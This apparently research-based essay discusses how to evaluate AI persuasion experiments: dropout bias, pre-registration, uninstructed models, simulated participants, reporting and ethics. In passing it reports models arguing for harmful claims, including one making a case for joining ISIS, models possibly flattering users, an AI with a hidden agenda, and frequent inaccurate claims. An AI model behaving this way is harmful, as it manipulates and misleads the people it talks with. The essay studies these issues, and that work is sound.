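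Dropout can be high. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in spoken conversations, ended with 29% fewer people than had passed its first attention check. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a second experiment in which 7.9% of the control group dropped out, compared with 11.6% of people who received a specific warning about AI persuasion. Both papers report p = 0.064 for a difference in dropout between groups and conclude that there was little or no evidence of one. But a result so close to the usual threshold does not show that dropout was equal, and even if the rates were equal, different kinds of people could have left each group.

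A method called Lee bounds shows how much unequal dropout could affect the result. Suppose evaluators assign 1,000 people to a text and 1,000 to a conversation, and 950 and 900 of them finish. Because the text group has 50 more finishers, the evaluators calculate its average twice, once without its 50 highest scores and once without its 50 lowest. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, each removal shifts the average by about 2.3 points. A conversational advantage of 3 points could then be anywhere from 0.7 to 5.3, before allowing for chance. The method assumes that everyone who finished the conversation would also have finished the text.

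In the contest with human persuaders, between 3.5% and 5.0% of people left each experiment after meeting their partner. Dropout differed between groups in the first two experiments, but the AI remained more persuasive across the full range of the Lee bounds, which account for uneven dropout. This kind of calculation can't account for people who would refuse the conversation outside a paid study.

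Evaluators should publish their main outcome measure, exclusion rules and statistical model before collecting data. Otherwise, they can try several analyses and report the most striking one. They should also state the largest difference they would consider negligible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set this limit at 3.7 points for their AI label. The label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Because the whole interval was within the limit, they could conclude that any effect was small, which is a stronger finding than failing to detect one. A comparison of conversation with text needs a stricter limit, since 3.7 points is more than conversation's advantage in either British experiment. A limit of 1 point would be more useful but would take many thousands of people per group.

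The timing of other questions matters as well. Suppose evaluators want to know whether people who trust AI are easier to persuade. If they ask about trust after the conversation, it may have changed the answer, but asking beforehand may put people on their guard. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. Asking in a separate survey a few days earlier should reduce both problems.

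### Models that nobody told to persuade

Most chatbot users talk to a model that has no instructions to change their minds, so an evaluation should include a group that talks to the model without such instructions. The usual measure of persuasion, the average change towards the model's assigned side, does not work well for this group because the model has no assigned side. If half the users move 5 points towards a housing policy and half move 5 points away from it, the average change is zero, even though the model has influenced everyone.

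*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared such changes with the results of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then ask for their opinions again. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals from earlier polls, and the rest talked about travel. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as tax, energy, voting and the rules for chatbots.

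Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations (p = 0.02 for US political issues and p = 0.01 for rules about AI). Opinions in the travel group showed no such pattern. The unrelated conversation about travel was especially important because half of the topics were about chatbots, and simply using one could have changed people's views of them.

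The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left it about the same (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

On US political issues, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points, regardless of direction. Some of that is ordinary variation between two answers to the same question, so the figure overstates the models' influence. Agreement with the polls doesn't show that a model persuaded people fairly, and a model might differ from an old poll because it has newer information. This kind of comparison is therefore most useful for finding proposals where a model's influence needs a closer look.

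### Simulated participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some evaluators have a second LLM play the person. This works well when they want to know what the persuading model does. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would try to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violence. Another model judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. Many models argued for harmful statements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made a case for joining ISIS. The simulated user did not need to react like a human, because such a message is an attempt to persuade no matter who receives it.

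Simulation can also show what models do when they aren't instructed to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) generated 6,000 everyday conversations between five models and simulated users with 15 styles of reply. This kind of study can record which persuasive techniques a model uses, but not whether they would change a person's mind.

Simulated users are a much less reliable measure of human belief change. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK rate three issues before and after reading Reddit comments. Six LLMs then predicted each person's second rating from their profile and first rating. Five of the six showed no clear bias in either direction, but the models' predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The simulated people also changed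 their opinions more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. When the models also had to generate the first ratings, they failed to predict the second ones.

Those participants only read comments, but simulated conversations have similar problems. Moore and colleagues had an LLM score how human a person's side of a conversation seemed, including how their opinion changed. Real people scored 80 out of 100 and ordinary simulated users about 65. A simulator that tracked several related beliefs scored 81. These scores measure how human a simulator seems to an LLM, not how well it predicts what people will believe. Changing the simulator also changed how the persuading models ranked, so an evaluator could pick the wrong model as the most dangerous.

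Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, asked LLMs to predict how much 1,035 people had changed their minds after seeking everyday advice from an AI that sometimes had a hidden agenda. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they explained roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models regularly predicted too much change and others too little.

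Evaluators can use simulated conversations to check a model for refusals, false claims and overlong replies before they recruit anyone. They still need human participants to measure how much the model changes people's beliefs.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a persuasion evaluation only if its report includes:

- the positions, how the evaluators chose them, and what participants thought at the start
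- the exact model, its full instructions, and how often it refused
- what each comparison group read or discussed, with the number of words and claims and the time spent
- the limits on length, and how long people actually talked
- how many people the evaluators assigned to each group, and how many left at each stage
- the analysis plan, any departures from it, and the results for every planned outcome
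- the share of false claims, and how the evaluators corrected them

Complete transcripts would make checking easier, but publishing them carries risks. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations from their contest and withheld the rest, because transcripts often contain personal information and could help someone train a more persuasive model. They did publish the measurements they took from the transcripts.

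### Exposing people to false claims

A live test of persuasion will probably mislead some participants. In the British study, 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate in the conversations researchers expected to be most persuasive. Evaluators can tell a model to use only accurate information, but it may still make inaccurate claims.

Evaluators can't fully warn people beforehand without changing the result, because disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its effect. They can still ask people to agree to a conversation that may contain misleading arguments, then explain the purpose afterwards, as Shen and colleagues did after their experiment with hidden agendas. But after a general explanation, someone who read 20 figures about rents still won't know which one was false. Software could check each conversation and send the person specific corrections, and evaluators could then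 ask for another rating to see whether the corrections had worked.

Testing people without their knowledge is much harder to defend. Kowal and colleagues point to a persuasion study on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView that avoided the most dangerous subjects but still raised severe ethical concerns because its researchers had not disclosed it.

Some topics are too dangerous to test on people, even with their consent. Evaluators can have a model talk to a simulated user to find out whether it is willing to recruit for a terrorist group, and they can measure how well it persuades real people about safer topics such as housing. But they cannot ethically measure how well it would recruit real people, so any figure for that will remain an estimate.
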